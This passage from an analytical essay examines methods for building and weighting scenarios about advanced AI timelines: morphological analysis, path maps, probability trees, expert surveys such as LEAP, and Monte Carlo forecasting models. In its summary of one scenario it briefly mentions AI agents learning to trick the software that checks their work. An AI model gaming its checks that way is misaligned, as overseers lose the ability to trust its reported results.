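Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. The staff examined pairs and groups of three, and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They published four examples:

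- They removed futures without automated AI research in which alignment remains unsolved, because they considered alignment less important if AI is less capable.
- They removed an arms race between America and China without automated AI research, because they doubted that AI would then become a high enough security priority.
- They removed futures in which one developer leads everyone by at least a year while America's lead over China is under a year, unless countries have agreed to coordinate AI development.
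- They removed powerful open models without large-scale misuse, explicitly not because this is unlikely, but because misuse matters more for policy and they wanted fewer scenarios.

Applied strictly, these four strikes would leave 210 combinations. Only the strike about America's lead rests mainly on the definitions of the parameters, and even that one removes a possible future, because America's lead would be under a year if a Chinese developer were more than a year ahead. The other three depend on political forecasts or on what the staff considered useful. A planner with different priorities would need to restore some of the removed combinations.

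The staff grouped the rest into about ten storylines and wrote them out year by year. From September 2024 they consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, but nobody directly affiliated with the industry. Some comments changed the scenarios. The first draft assumed an arms race would end in open conflict. Experts suggested it might instead settle into a long stand-off, so the final version has both endings.

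In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Although they started with 25 parameters, they place the scenarios on only two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is, and describe the positions as approximate.

The mechanisms return in the stories. In The Plateau, progress slows because high-quality data runs out, a factor the staff had removed from the parameter list. Artificial data disappoints, and AI agents learn to trick the software that checks their work. In 2027 the leading company tries a training run with five times as much compute as any public model used. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and investment collapses. In the other, it succeeds, rivals copy it, and people use open models for a wave of cyberattacks.

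### Mapping paths in a workshop

Morphological analysis describes a future as a finished combination of factors, without recording the order of events. *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, which Gruetzemacher and Paradice presented at the 2019 AGI conference, proposes a method that keeps this order. They adapted it from scenario network mapping, which dates from 2005.

They were responding to a 2009 workshop that had tried to draw a roadmap to AGI. Its organisers had hoped for a clear route but found many possible ones, with no way to tell in advance which was easiest. Participants also struggled to agree because each preferred a route that suited their own design for AGI.

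In the proposed method, 15 to 20 experts meet for four sessions, which can fit into two days. In the first, they choose important recent advances and build an event tree for each. They write the advance on a large sticky note in the middle of a sheet, with what led to it on the left and what could follow on the right. In the second session, one group works forward from current technology while another works backward from different ideas of AGI. In the third, a facilitator joins the trees with ribbon to form a map, and the experts vote on which parts matter and look for gaps. In the last, they finalize the map and add milestones for judging progress.

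The result is a network in which paths can split, cross and rejoin. For example, two routes to AGI might both need continual learning, and a planner could see that failing to develop it would block both. Organisations can add new events to the map as they happen. But Gruetzemacher and Paradice had tried the process in only one development workshop, with early-career researchers, so there was little evidence that it would work better than the 2009 roadmap. Voting could also remove an unpopular route that later turns out to matter.

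### Trees, grids and morphological analysis

| Method | Transparency | Coverage | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | High, since a reader can follow each answer to its result | Limited to the questions and branches that the author includes | Low |
| Grid | High, since every combination has a visible cell | Complete for two or three parameters, but nothing outside them | Low at first, but it grows with every parameter |
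| Morphological analysis | High only if the analysts publish every strike and explain the grouping | Many parameters and combinations, until strikes remove some | High, often with hundreds of pairs to judge |

Grouping is the hardest part of morphological analysis to check. The Centre's four published exclusions alone would have left 210 combinations for its staff to group into ten storylines, and another team could have produced a different ten. An algorithm makes the grouping repeatable, but the analyst still chooses the number of groups and what counts as similar.

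Listing all the combinations of Qureshi's parameters, as morphological analysis does, would have revealed the one missing from her tree, in which scaling continues and automated research begins but adds little. A tree is still easier to explain to a minister and can show that one development has to come before another. It therefore makes sense to look for missing futures with morphological analysis and present the important ones as a tree.

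### Expert forecasts and causal maps

Katzke objects that Kilian and colleagues built their scenarios from expert forecasts. The four scenarios may accurately describe what the experts expected, but they predict the future only as well as those experts can. Kilian and colleagues accept that expert judgement has a poor record in this field and say they don't aim to predict a particular path. Even so, they rate Emergence as less likely than the other three. In Emergence, advanced AI arrives before 2042, which participants considered the least likely of the three periods. By early 2026, the median date for AGI on Metaculus was well before 2042.

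A better survey could correct some of the faults. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who took part in up to three rounds, with 79% completing all of them. For most questions, they rated only the areas they knew. They also estimated probability distributions for the severity of harm, which prevents likelihoods from adding up to 151%. But a larger, more careful panel still makes forecasts, and its members can share a mistaken assumption.

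Katzke's criticism also applies to sets built without a survey, because experts decide which combinations to strike. It applies less strongly there because someone who strikes a pair can give a reason that others can dispute, as with "compute stops, full loop", while an average of 79 ratings contains no argument to examine.

Causal maps are another way to handle many parameters. Katzke's example is *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, which identifies 26 parameters that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, either directly or through each other. Each parameter has its own smaller model, and a diagram shows what influences what. To test a policy, someone can change the parameter it would affect and follow the consequences through the map, without first writing a set of scenarios.

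In the small case, a map would have arrows from compute to experiments, from experiments to better algorithms, and from better algorithms to the amount of research that existing chips can support. The planner would have to estimate how far better algorithms could make up for a lack of new chips, which is what the researchers disagree about. She would no longer have to declare "compute stops, full loop" possible or impossible.

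Katzke considers this approach fragile because the map requires a great deal of work before its authors can use it, and because a simple diagram probably can't capture complex, unprecedented events. He adds that safety engineers have moved away from plain cause-and-effect models for similar reasons. Feedback loops such as recursive improvement are also hard to include, because the standard methods for calculating probabilities from a map don't allow arrows to form a circle. Drawing every parameter again for each year avoids the circle, but 26 parameters over ten years would need 260 boxes, not counting the smaller models inside them.

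## Why a list of plausible scenarios does not yield a probability

When Qureshi posted a summary of her Convergence Analysis report on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wished the scenarios had come with numbers. Without them, the reader found it "hard to say" whether seven "plausibles" add up to a "likely".

Qureshi essentially agreed that forecasts would have improved the report. She had planned to put a basic model in an appendix, but her first attempt was "wildly sensitive" to small changes in each parameter, and she didn't have the capacity to produce forecasts she considered meaningful. She hoped people would use the report mainly to understand the debate about timelines, and less to judge whether short timelines were likely.

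Even so, she had concluded in the report that the number of routes should strengthen people's belief in TAI by 2035, and argued that new developments keep adding to the evidence for short timelines. New evidence could justify a higher probability even if she had described only one route, but it is less clear what the other six routes add.

Nick Bostrom drew a similar inference in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered five paths to an intellect far beyond any human one: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He argued that having several paths makes it more likely that we will get there eventually. In *SRG 4*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant objected that there are not really many paths and that they are not independent. The participant argued that organisations probably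 can't become much more intelligent and that enhancing people has limits too, which leaves only digital minds. Someone replied that a team of people with better and better AI would have no upper limit, but another comment pointed out that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. The organisational path would depend on the AI path succeeding, so it would hardly count as separate.

Bostrom's inference also has no deadline. If one path turns out to be blocked, people can try another and lose only time. Qureshi's routes have to reach TAI by 2035, so a few years spent on a blocked path could mean missing that date.

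### Adding up the routes

Suppose that seven routes each have a 5% chance of producing TAI by 2035. If the routes are independent, the chance that all seven fail is 0.95^7, or about 70%, which leaves about a 30% chance that TAI arrives. If at most one route can succeed, their chances add up to 35%. If they all depend on the same premise, and it has only a 30% chance of being true, the chance of arrival can't exceed 30%, no matter how many routes there are.

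| Chance of each route | Seven independent routes | Seven exclusive routes | Seven routes that share a premise with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 5% | 30% | 35% | 22% |
| 20% | 79% | Impossible, since the total would be 140% | 30% |

The last column assumes that the routes are independent once the premise is true. The same seven routes at 20% each can make TAI fairly likely or fairly unlikely, depending on how the routes are related.

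The five scenarios from Qureshi's tree are exclusive, because every future follows a single branch. Her other two could overlap with those five, so adding the probabilities of all seven gives only a rough total. If "likely" means more than 50%, the seven together are likely only if their probabilities average more than about 7%. But a plausible scenario might have a probability of 0.1% or 10%, so seven of them could total 0.7% or 70%.

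The number of scenarios doesn't indicate a probability either, because an author can change it without learning anything about AI. Qureshi's Rising Tide scenario covers futures in which AI systems take over AI research and futures in which they don't. If she had split it in two, she would have had eight scenarios and the same chance of TAI. Authors may also choose scenarios for reasons other than their probability. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. That is sensible advice for planning, but following it will produce a set with more alarming scenarios than their probabilities justify.

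Qureshi's argument is really about backups. If one route slows down, she says, another mechanism may start to work in time. For two routes, A and B, the calculation is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B if A has failed)

Suppose two routes, A and B, each have a 40% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If B has only a 10% chance once A has failed, the combined chance drops to 46%. If B has a 60% chance once A has failed, perhaps because researchers and money move to it, the combined chance rises to 76%. All three cases are consistent with each route having a 40% chance on its own.

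If compute scaling stalls, the chance that automated research still leads to AGI could be low or high. A shortage of data that stops scaling might also weaken automated research, but a company that can no longer gain much from larger models might move its chips and staff into automating research. To estimate the total probability of AGI, a planner has to judge how likely the second route is to work in the circumstances that made the first one fail, and a list of routes does not include that estimate.

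The routes also share some premises. None of the seven is likely to succeed if a war cuts off the supply of chips or governments stop advanced AI development. All of them also require TAI to be close enough to reach in ten years. Qureshi is right that someone who doubts compute scaling can still believe in New Engine. But in the earlier calculation, where automated research tripled the rate of progress from 2030, even Dual Engine covered only 20 years' worth of progress at the 2025 rate by 2035. Someone who thinks TAI is 40 years away at that rate would have to reject all five tree scenarios, unless she expected a much greater acceleration.

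### What a newly noticed route adds

Part of the inference still holds despite these objections. Suppose a forecaster who has considered only compute scaling gives TAI by 2035 a 20% chance. She then reads about automated research and realises that it could produce TAI even if scaling fails. Her estimate should go up, because it left out futures in which TAI arrives that way.

How much her estimate rises depends on how likely she thinks automated research is to succeed if scaling isn't enough, which she still has to judge. She thinks there is an 80% chance that scaling won't be enough. If automated research would then have a 5% chance of succeeding, her estimate rises by four percentage points, to 24%. If it would have a 50% chance, her estimate rises by 40 points, to 60%. The description of the route could be the same in both cases.

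Her estimate may also already include the route. Careful forecasters often reserve some probability for developments they haven't thought of. If she had set aside ten percentage points for these, and automated research is one of them, she should move some of those points to the new route before adding any more. If she took her estimate from a survey of researchers, she can't easily tell whether the respondents had already considered automated research when they gave 2047 as their median date.

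Obstacles work the same way in the opposite direction. In her summary for Convergence Analysis, Qureshi lists four things other than compute that might hold progress back, such as a lack of data, and six reasons why compute might grow too slowly, such as limits on chip manufacturing. A forecaster who had overlooked one of these should lower her estimate. But comparing the ten plausible obstacles with the seven plausible routes would not show whether TAI by 2035 is probable, and neither would counting the routes alone.

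### Putting numbers on the tree

Qureshi's tree can produce a probability if someone supplies a number for each branch. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that compute scaling meets a serious bottleneck. If it doesn't, there is a 0.5 chance that direct recursive improvement begins, in which case it accelerates progress and produces TAI by 2035. If that improvement never begins, TAI arrives only if it was near enough for scaling to reach, and the chance of that is also 0.5.

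If there is a bottleneck, indirect loops have a 0.3 chance of overcoming it, and TAI again has to be near enough (a 0.5 chance). If they fail, direct recursive improvement has a 0.4 chance of beginning. If it begins, it has a 0.4 chance of being strong enough to accelerate progress, and TAI then arrives by 2035. Otherwise the improvement is moderate and only sustains the current rate, so TAI has to be near enough (a 0.5 chance).

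The chance of each scenario is the product of the numbers along its branch.

| Scenario | Calculation | Chance of TAI by 2035 this way |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Engine | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.200 |
| Straight Path | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Rising Tide | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.090 |
| New Engine | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.067 |
| New Spark | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Total | | 0.51 |

Reporting this as "TAI by 2035 is slightly more likely than not" would depend on small differences in the inputs. The total falls to 0.35 if each input moves by 0.1 against early arrival, and rises to 0.66 if each moves by 0.1 in favour.

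| Input | Against | Central | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling meets a serious bottleneck | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recursive improvement begins, if there is no bottleneck | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Indirect loops overcome the bottleneck | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Direct recursive improvement begins, if they don't | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| It is strong enough to accelerate progress | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
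| TAI is near enough, wherever this matters | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| TAI by 2035 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

A difference of 0.1 is small for questions like these. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If each input moves by 0.2, the total ranges from 0.19 to 0.79. Changing only the chance that TAI is near enough, from 0.1 to 0.9, raises the total from 0.32 to 0.70.

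The structure of the tree also contains assumptions. The calculation treats every direct loop that isn't strong as moderate, so it assigns no probability to Qureshi's remaining possibility, a loop too weak to overcome the bottlenecks. If half of the loops treated as moderate are too weak, New Spark's probability falls from 0.050 to 0.025. Suppose also that half of the loops that begin without a bottleneck add little, a combination missing from her named scenarios. In those futures, TAI arrives only if scaling can reach it. The total then falls from 0.51 to 0.43, although none of the original inputs has changed.

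The calculation also uses 0.5 for "near enough" in every scenario, even though a stall leaves less time for progress. If the figure is 0.4 in Rising Tide and New Spark, where progress stalls first, the original total falls to 0.48. Adding LLM Hybrid and Intelligent Network would raise the total, but only by including futures in which the five other scenarios don't already produce TAI. If a new approach succeeded in 10% of those futures, it would add about five percentage points.

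Qureshi did not describe her trial model in her reply, but models that compound growth over many years can be far more sensitive than this tree. If capability-relevant inputs grow threefold a year, they grow about 59,000-fold in a decade. At fourfold a year, they grow about a million-fold, nearly 18 times as much. If the model then compares the result with an uncertain threshold for TAI, a modest change in the growth rate can move the projected arrival date from one side of 2035 to the other. It was reasonable to leave such a model out, but doing so makes the qualitative argument's sensitivity to the same uncertainties harder to see without reducing it.

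### Why detailed routes seem likely

People who read several vivid accounts of how TAI could arrive will probably think it more likely afterward, even if they learned nothing that justifies the change. Psychologists have studied two reasons for this effect.

In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two things happening together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who had been concerned about discrimination and social justice as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

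Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on forecasts are closer to scenario writing. They asked one group of students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group for the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake, even though the first estimate should also cover floods caused by earthquakes.

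Professional analysts made the same error. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 of them similar questions. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the chance of both that and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

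The earthquake and the invasion each supply a cause. A mechanism-based scenario does the same for AGI, and much of its value is that a reader can examine the cause and look for signs of it. But "AGI by 2035 because automated research takes over after scaling stalls" can't be more likely than "AGI by 2035". A reader who finds the longer statement more convincing should check whether the explanation provides evidence or only makes the event easier to imagine. The wording of a question also affects how often people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about heart attacks in a health survey, 65% of participants made this error when the question used percentages, but only 25% did when it asked how many people out of 100.

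The other reason is the unpacking effect, which Tversky and Derek Koehler described in *Support Theory* (1994). In their experiment, 120 Stanford undergraduates estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Some judged a broad category, such as "natural causes", while others judged its parts.

| Category | Estimate for the whole category | Sum of the estimates for its parts | Actual share |
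|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes (heart disease, cancer, other) | 58% | 73% | About 92% |
| Unnatural causes (accident, homicide, other) | 32% | 53% | About 8% |

Breaking a category into parts made it seem more likely, and the estimates for the parts of the two categories added up to 126%. Breaking them up made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. So when listing the routes to AGI raises an estimate, the list may have corrected an oversight or added an error, and the rise alone doesn't show which.

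Qureshi splits TAI by 2035 into seven scenarios but leaves TAI after 2035 as a single possibility. If readers respond as the students did, they will assign too much probability to TAI by 2035. Seven detailed scenarios in which progress stalls could have the opposite effect.

People also tend to neglect whatever a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed participants a diagram of reasons a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a faulty fuel system, with a final branch for "all other problems". Participants who saw the full diagram gave the final branch a probability of 0.078. Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its probability should have risen to 0.468, but this group gave it only 0.140. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. Readers of a set of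 AGI scenarios may likewise underestimate the probability of paths it omits, such as a replacement for language models or a deliberate slowdown.

Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In the early 1990s he asked specialists to estimate the chances of different futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. He then had them work through more detailed scenarios of how each future could come about and estimate the chances again. The exercise made many outcomes seem more likely, and the total rose well above 100%. The effect was larger for open-minded experts, who drew on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters, than for experts who explained most events with one big idea. Because the open-minded experts were readier to see how an unfamiliar future might happen, they gave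 too much probability to too many futures.

Scenario planners often recommend scenario exercises because they make people less attached to a single expected future. Tetlock's results suggest that they do, but that they can also make people's probability estimates worse. His experts at least had a check, because their estimates for a full set of outcomes had to add up to 100%. Someone who reads about seven routes to early TAI has no such check unless she also estimates the chance that TAI comes later or never.

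None of these experiments concerned AI, and most compared answers from people who saw different questions. A forecaster who sees the broad event and its parts side by side can notice the contradiction and correct it. Still, the experiments show that how likely TAI seems to her after reading the scenarios is poor evidence of how likely it is.

### Long chains of multiplied probabilities

People who know about the conjunction fallacy may try to avoid it by splitting a forecast into steps and multiplying their probabilities, but this can produce the opposite error. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is Less Than 1% Likely* (2023). They gave ten conditions for AI to be able to do nearly all human work, including physical work, at competitive cost by 2043.

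Five conditions concern technology and production. Developers would have to invent the necessary algorithms (60%), find a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), make such AI cheap enough to run (16%), produce cheap and capable robots (60%), and greatly expand the supply of chips and power (46%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 1.1%. The other five require the world to avoid serious delays from regulation (70%), AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%), and economic depression (95%). Multiplying these gives 38%, and multiplying the two results gives an overall chance of 0.4%.

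Multiplying the figures is correct if each one is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders intended their figures this way, but such figures are hard to estimate. In a world where AI already has excellent algorithms and learns faster than people, it might well be helping to design robots and cheaper software, so the later steps should be much more likely than they look today. One critic argued that the five technological conditions are different aspects of a single trend. In the extreme case, where any future that meets the hardest condition also meets the other four, their joint chance would be 16% rather than 1.1%, and the overall chance would be about 6%, or 15 times the published figure.

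The same difficulty affected the estimate for war. The critic accepted that a war over Taiwan could derail AI as long as most advanced chips are made there. But the estimate applies only to futures in which chip production has expanded enormously, and factories might by then be spread across many countries. One of the pair replied that this was a great criticism and that their odds for Taiwan might be too closely tied to where chips are made today.

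A chain also leaves out other ways of reaching the target. The critic pointed out that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had included events that could push the world off the path to transformative AI, but none that could push it back on. He suggested three: an international race to build AGI, a very expensive AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. These resemble the political, scientific and economic feedback loops that Qureshi describes. If the three events were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 14%, and the overall estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. If each had a 1% chance, the estimate would still rise to about 3%.

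The critic admitted that derailing progress could be easier than rescuing it. If the technological conditions are as unlikely as the original figures imply, most futures would miss the 2043 deadline by decades, so a single favourable event might not be enough. Even so, the authors conceded in their reply that they had assigned no probability to favourable events, that including them leads to much higher estimates, and that doing so was very reasonable.

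The statistician Nate Silver made this mistake in August 2015, when he divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and calculated that a 50% chance of surviving each would give him about a 2% chance of winning. Trump won the nomination the following year. A candidate who survives three stages has usually shown strengths that help him in the fourth, so 50% was probably too low for the later stages. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but Silver later concluded that he had misjudged Trump's chances.

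The number of steps affects the answer in the same way as the number of routes. If an analyst divides a development into five steps and gives each an 80% chance, the product is 33%. With ten steps at 80% each, it is 11%. People who picture a whole story tend to overlook how much each extra condition lowers its probability, while those who multiply steps tend to overlook how much the earlier steps support the later ones and how many other stories lead to the same outcome. A tree can contain both mistakes, because it multiplies along each branch and adds across the branches.

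### A story mistaken for a date

Readers can also infer a probability from a single scenario when its authors never gave one. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a year in the title of *AI 2027*, called the scenario their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They also said that being concrete meant depicting only one of many possible futures. A reader who saw the title and the phrase "best guess" could easily conclude that they expected AGI in 2027, and perhaps even thought it more likely than not by then.

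In November 2025, more than seven months after AI 2027 was published, its authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year, and their median dates were somewhat later.

The two can be several years apart when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster divides her probability like this:

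| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 14% | 19% |
| 2028 | 12% | 31% |
| 2029 | 10% | 41% |
| 2030 | 8% | 49% |
| 2031 | 7% | 56% |
| After 2031, or never | 44% | 100% |

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks AGI is most likely to arrive in 2027, but her median is 2031, and she gives an 81% chance that it won't arrive by the end of 2027. She could honestly set a scenario in 2027 even though she doesn't expect AGI by then. The events in the scenario are even less likely than AGI arriving that year. If AGI had a 14% chance of arriving in 2027, and the story's account of how it is built and what follows had a one-in-ten chance of being broadly right given that arrival, the whole story would have a 1.4% chance.

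The correction in the note explained what the original year had meant, whereas Kokotajlo's later move to about 2030 was a new forecast. The correction would have been just as necessary if no one had revised a forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and their scenario to the US military's Taiwan wargames. Few people would take a wargame set in 2027 as a forecast that war will begin that year. Readers have more reason to take *AI 2027* as a forecast of its date, because it presents its story as a prediction and is set in a year chosen partly for its likelihood.

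They also say that describing a possibility in full can make someone realise that it is more or less likely than she had thought. This may happen when she tries to write a step and finds that she can't explain it. But Tetlock's experts mostly raised their estimates, so a writer whose estimate has risen by the end of a story should be able to name the fact or argument that raised it.

A scenario can be very improbable as a whole and still contain good forecasts. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021), got many things wrong. It also anticipated AI systems that reason in written steps, the use of more computing power when a model runs, sweeping controls on chip exports, and $100 million training runs. Each of those predictions could be likely, and worth acting on, even if the chance of the entire sequence was close to zero.

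## Ways to put probabilities on scenarios, and the case for leaving them out

Researchers have tried to assign probabilities to scenarios by asking experts, simulating the mechanisms, and forecasting nearer events that would favour one scenario over another. Others prefer to leave them out, and climate scientists have argued about that choice since 2000.

### Asking experts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers who answer new questions every month. In the first round they read descriptions of three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put much the same scenarios to a different group, and summarise them along these lines:

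- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can finish research in months or even days that would have taken years.

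The institute then asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". On average, the experts expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. But the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally reported these shares as probabilities, giving rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

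In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that the survey question hadn't asked for probabilities. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, for example, doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous critic titotal shows how far the probability of a scenario can differ from the probability that a panel will choose it. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. By her estimates, the panel has a 36% chance of choosing "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

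The share of panelists who choose "rapid" is also a different quantity from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose she expects 85% of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by her probabilities, or about 35%. If someone with the same expectations answered 23%, that would imply she gave rapid progress only about a 5% chance. The share is sure to match the probability only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

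Probably few respondents worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, and the superforecaster David Mathers admitted that he had misread it. So nobody can be sure how respondents interpreted the question behind the 23% figure.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the institute's report, soon agreed that it should say "best matching", but still defended calling the results probabilities because the institute was using the panel's later judgement as a stand-in for the truth. By early December 2025 the institute had changed its mind and rewritten the passages to give shares of panelists. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version.

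The institute's staff continued to defend asking about the panel because, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, the institute can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, its research director, added that the question separates a stubborn person's own view from what that person expects peers to say. titotal replied that one answer can't separate the two. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will answer at random. It would be better to ask for each expert's own probability first, then add questions about the panel that the institute can score.

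Bouchard also thinks the slow scenario assumes too much progress for the lowest option. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, although the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Respondents who saw this as the least progress they could choose may have raised their expectations. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Only a second version of the question, with less progress in its lowest option, could show how much the wording mattered.

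Karger and colleagues asked respondents for their own probabilities, which avoids the confusion over votes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of their paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists on average gave moderate progress a probability of 47% and rapid progress 14%. But the answers also depended on which economists responded, or when. The median probability for rapid progress was 10% in that survey and 20% among LEAP's economists, who answered a shortened version in February and early March 2026.

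LEAP has since also asked experts for a probability, though still about what the panel will conclude. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for the year this happens, if it does, is 2050. Averages and medians like these hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

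None of these surveys would give probabilities for Qureshi's scenarios. LEAP's scenarios describe how far AI has come by 2030, not what drove it, so an expert who expects rapid progress might have Dual Engine or New Engine in mind. If the institute asked about mechanisms instead, the panel would have to vote on whether, for example, indirect loops had overcome a bottleneck, which might be even harder to agree on than the speed of progress.

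### Simulating the mechanisms

A simulation derives probabilities from assumptions about how the mechanisms work. Two examples are Davidson's 2023 model, described earlier, and the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in December 2025. Both can run many times with randomly drawn inputs, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. Simplified, one run goes like this:

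1. The computer draws a value for each uncertain input from a range that the modellers chose. The inputs include how fast compute will grow and how quickly research gets harder.
2. It calculates how much research AI systems can do, given their current compute and algorithms.
3. It combines this with the work of human researchers and the compute available for experiments, which gives the total research effort.
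4. It calculates how much this effort improves the algorithms, and adds the growth in compute.
5. It moves forward a little in time and repeats steps 2 to 4 with the improved AI systems. When AI reaches a milestone, such as automating all of a company's programming, the computer records the date.

The dates from thousands of runs form a distribution. If AI reaches the milestone by 2035 in 6,000 of 10,000 runs, the model's estimated probability of that outcome is 60%.

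A few inputs usually determine most of the result. In Davidson's model, one is the effective compute needed to train an AI system that can do all cognitive tasks. Another is how much less compute is needed for a system that can do only a fifth of them. If the difference is small, AI goes from useful to fully capable very quickly. Davidson gave about a 50% chance that going from a fifth of the tasks to all of them would take less than three years. The range for the first input can account for uncertainty about how much compute AGI needs, but not about whether compute is the right thing to measure.

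The AI Futures Model relies on time horizons, which METR measures. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The modellers have to judge how fast the horizon will grow and how long a horizon AI needs to replace programmers.

A toy calculation shows how much depends on these judgements. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person eight hours. The task length must double eight times to reach 2,048 hours, about one working year, and 15 times to reach about 130 working years. Assume the first doubling takes either four or seven months, and that later doublings either take the same time or are each 10% shorter than the one before.

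| Task length needed | First doubling | Time needed if doublings stay the same | Time needed if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 4 months | 32 months | 23 months |
| One working year | 7 months | 56 months | 40 months |
| 130 working years | 4 months | 60 months | 32 months |
| 130 working years | 7 months | 105 months | 56 months |

The answers range from under two years to almost nine. In the last column, the total time cannot exceed ten times the length of the first doubling, however many doublings AI needs. If the first doubling takes four months, AI can do tasks of any length within 40 months, even if it starts with tasks that take one second.

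In 2025 titotal raised this objection to the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027*, which gave considerable weight to shrinking doublings. Lifland corrected some errors that titotal had found, and replied that later doublings may be easier because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project. That is a sensible reason to expect shrinking doublings, but it doesn't show whether each will be 10% or 2% shorter than the last, or when the shrinking will start. The December 2025 model put the full automation of coding several years later than its predecessor had, largely because the modellers now expected less help from AI before that point.

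Readers may also give too much weight to agreement between a scenario and a simulation that were not developed independently. The *AI 2027* team, for example, worked on the story and the supporting forecasts in parallel for months and edited each in light of the other. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the core assumptions of such models, publish how sensitive the results are, and compare predictions with events, as people do for climate and economic models.

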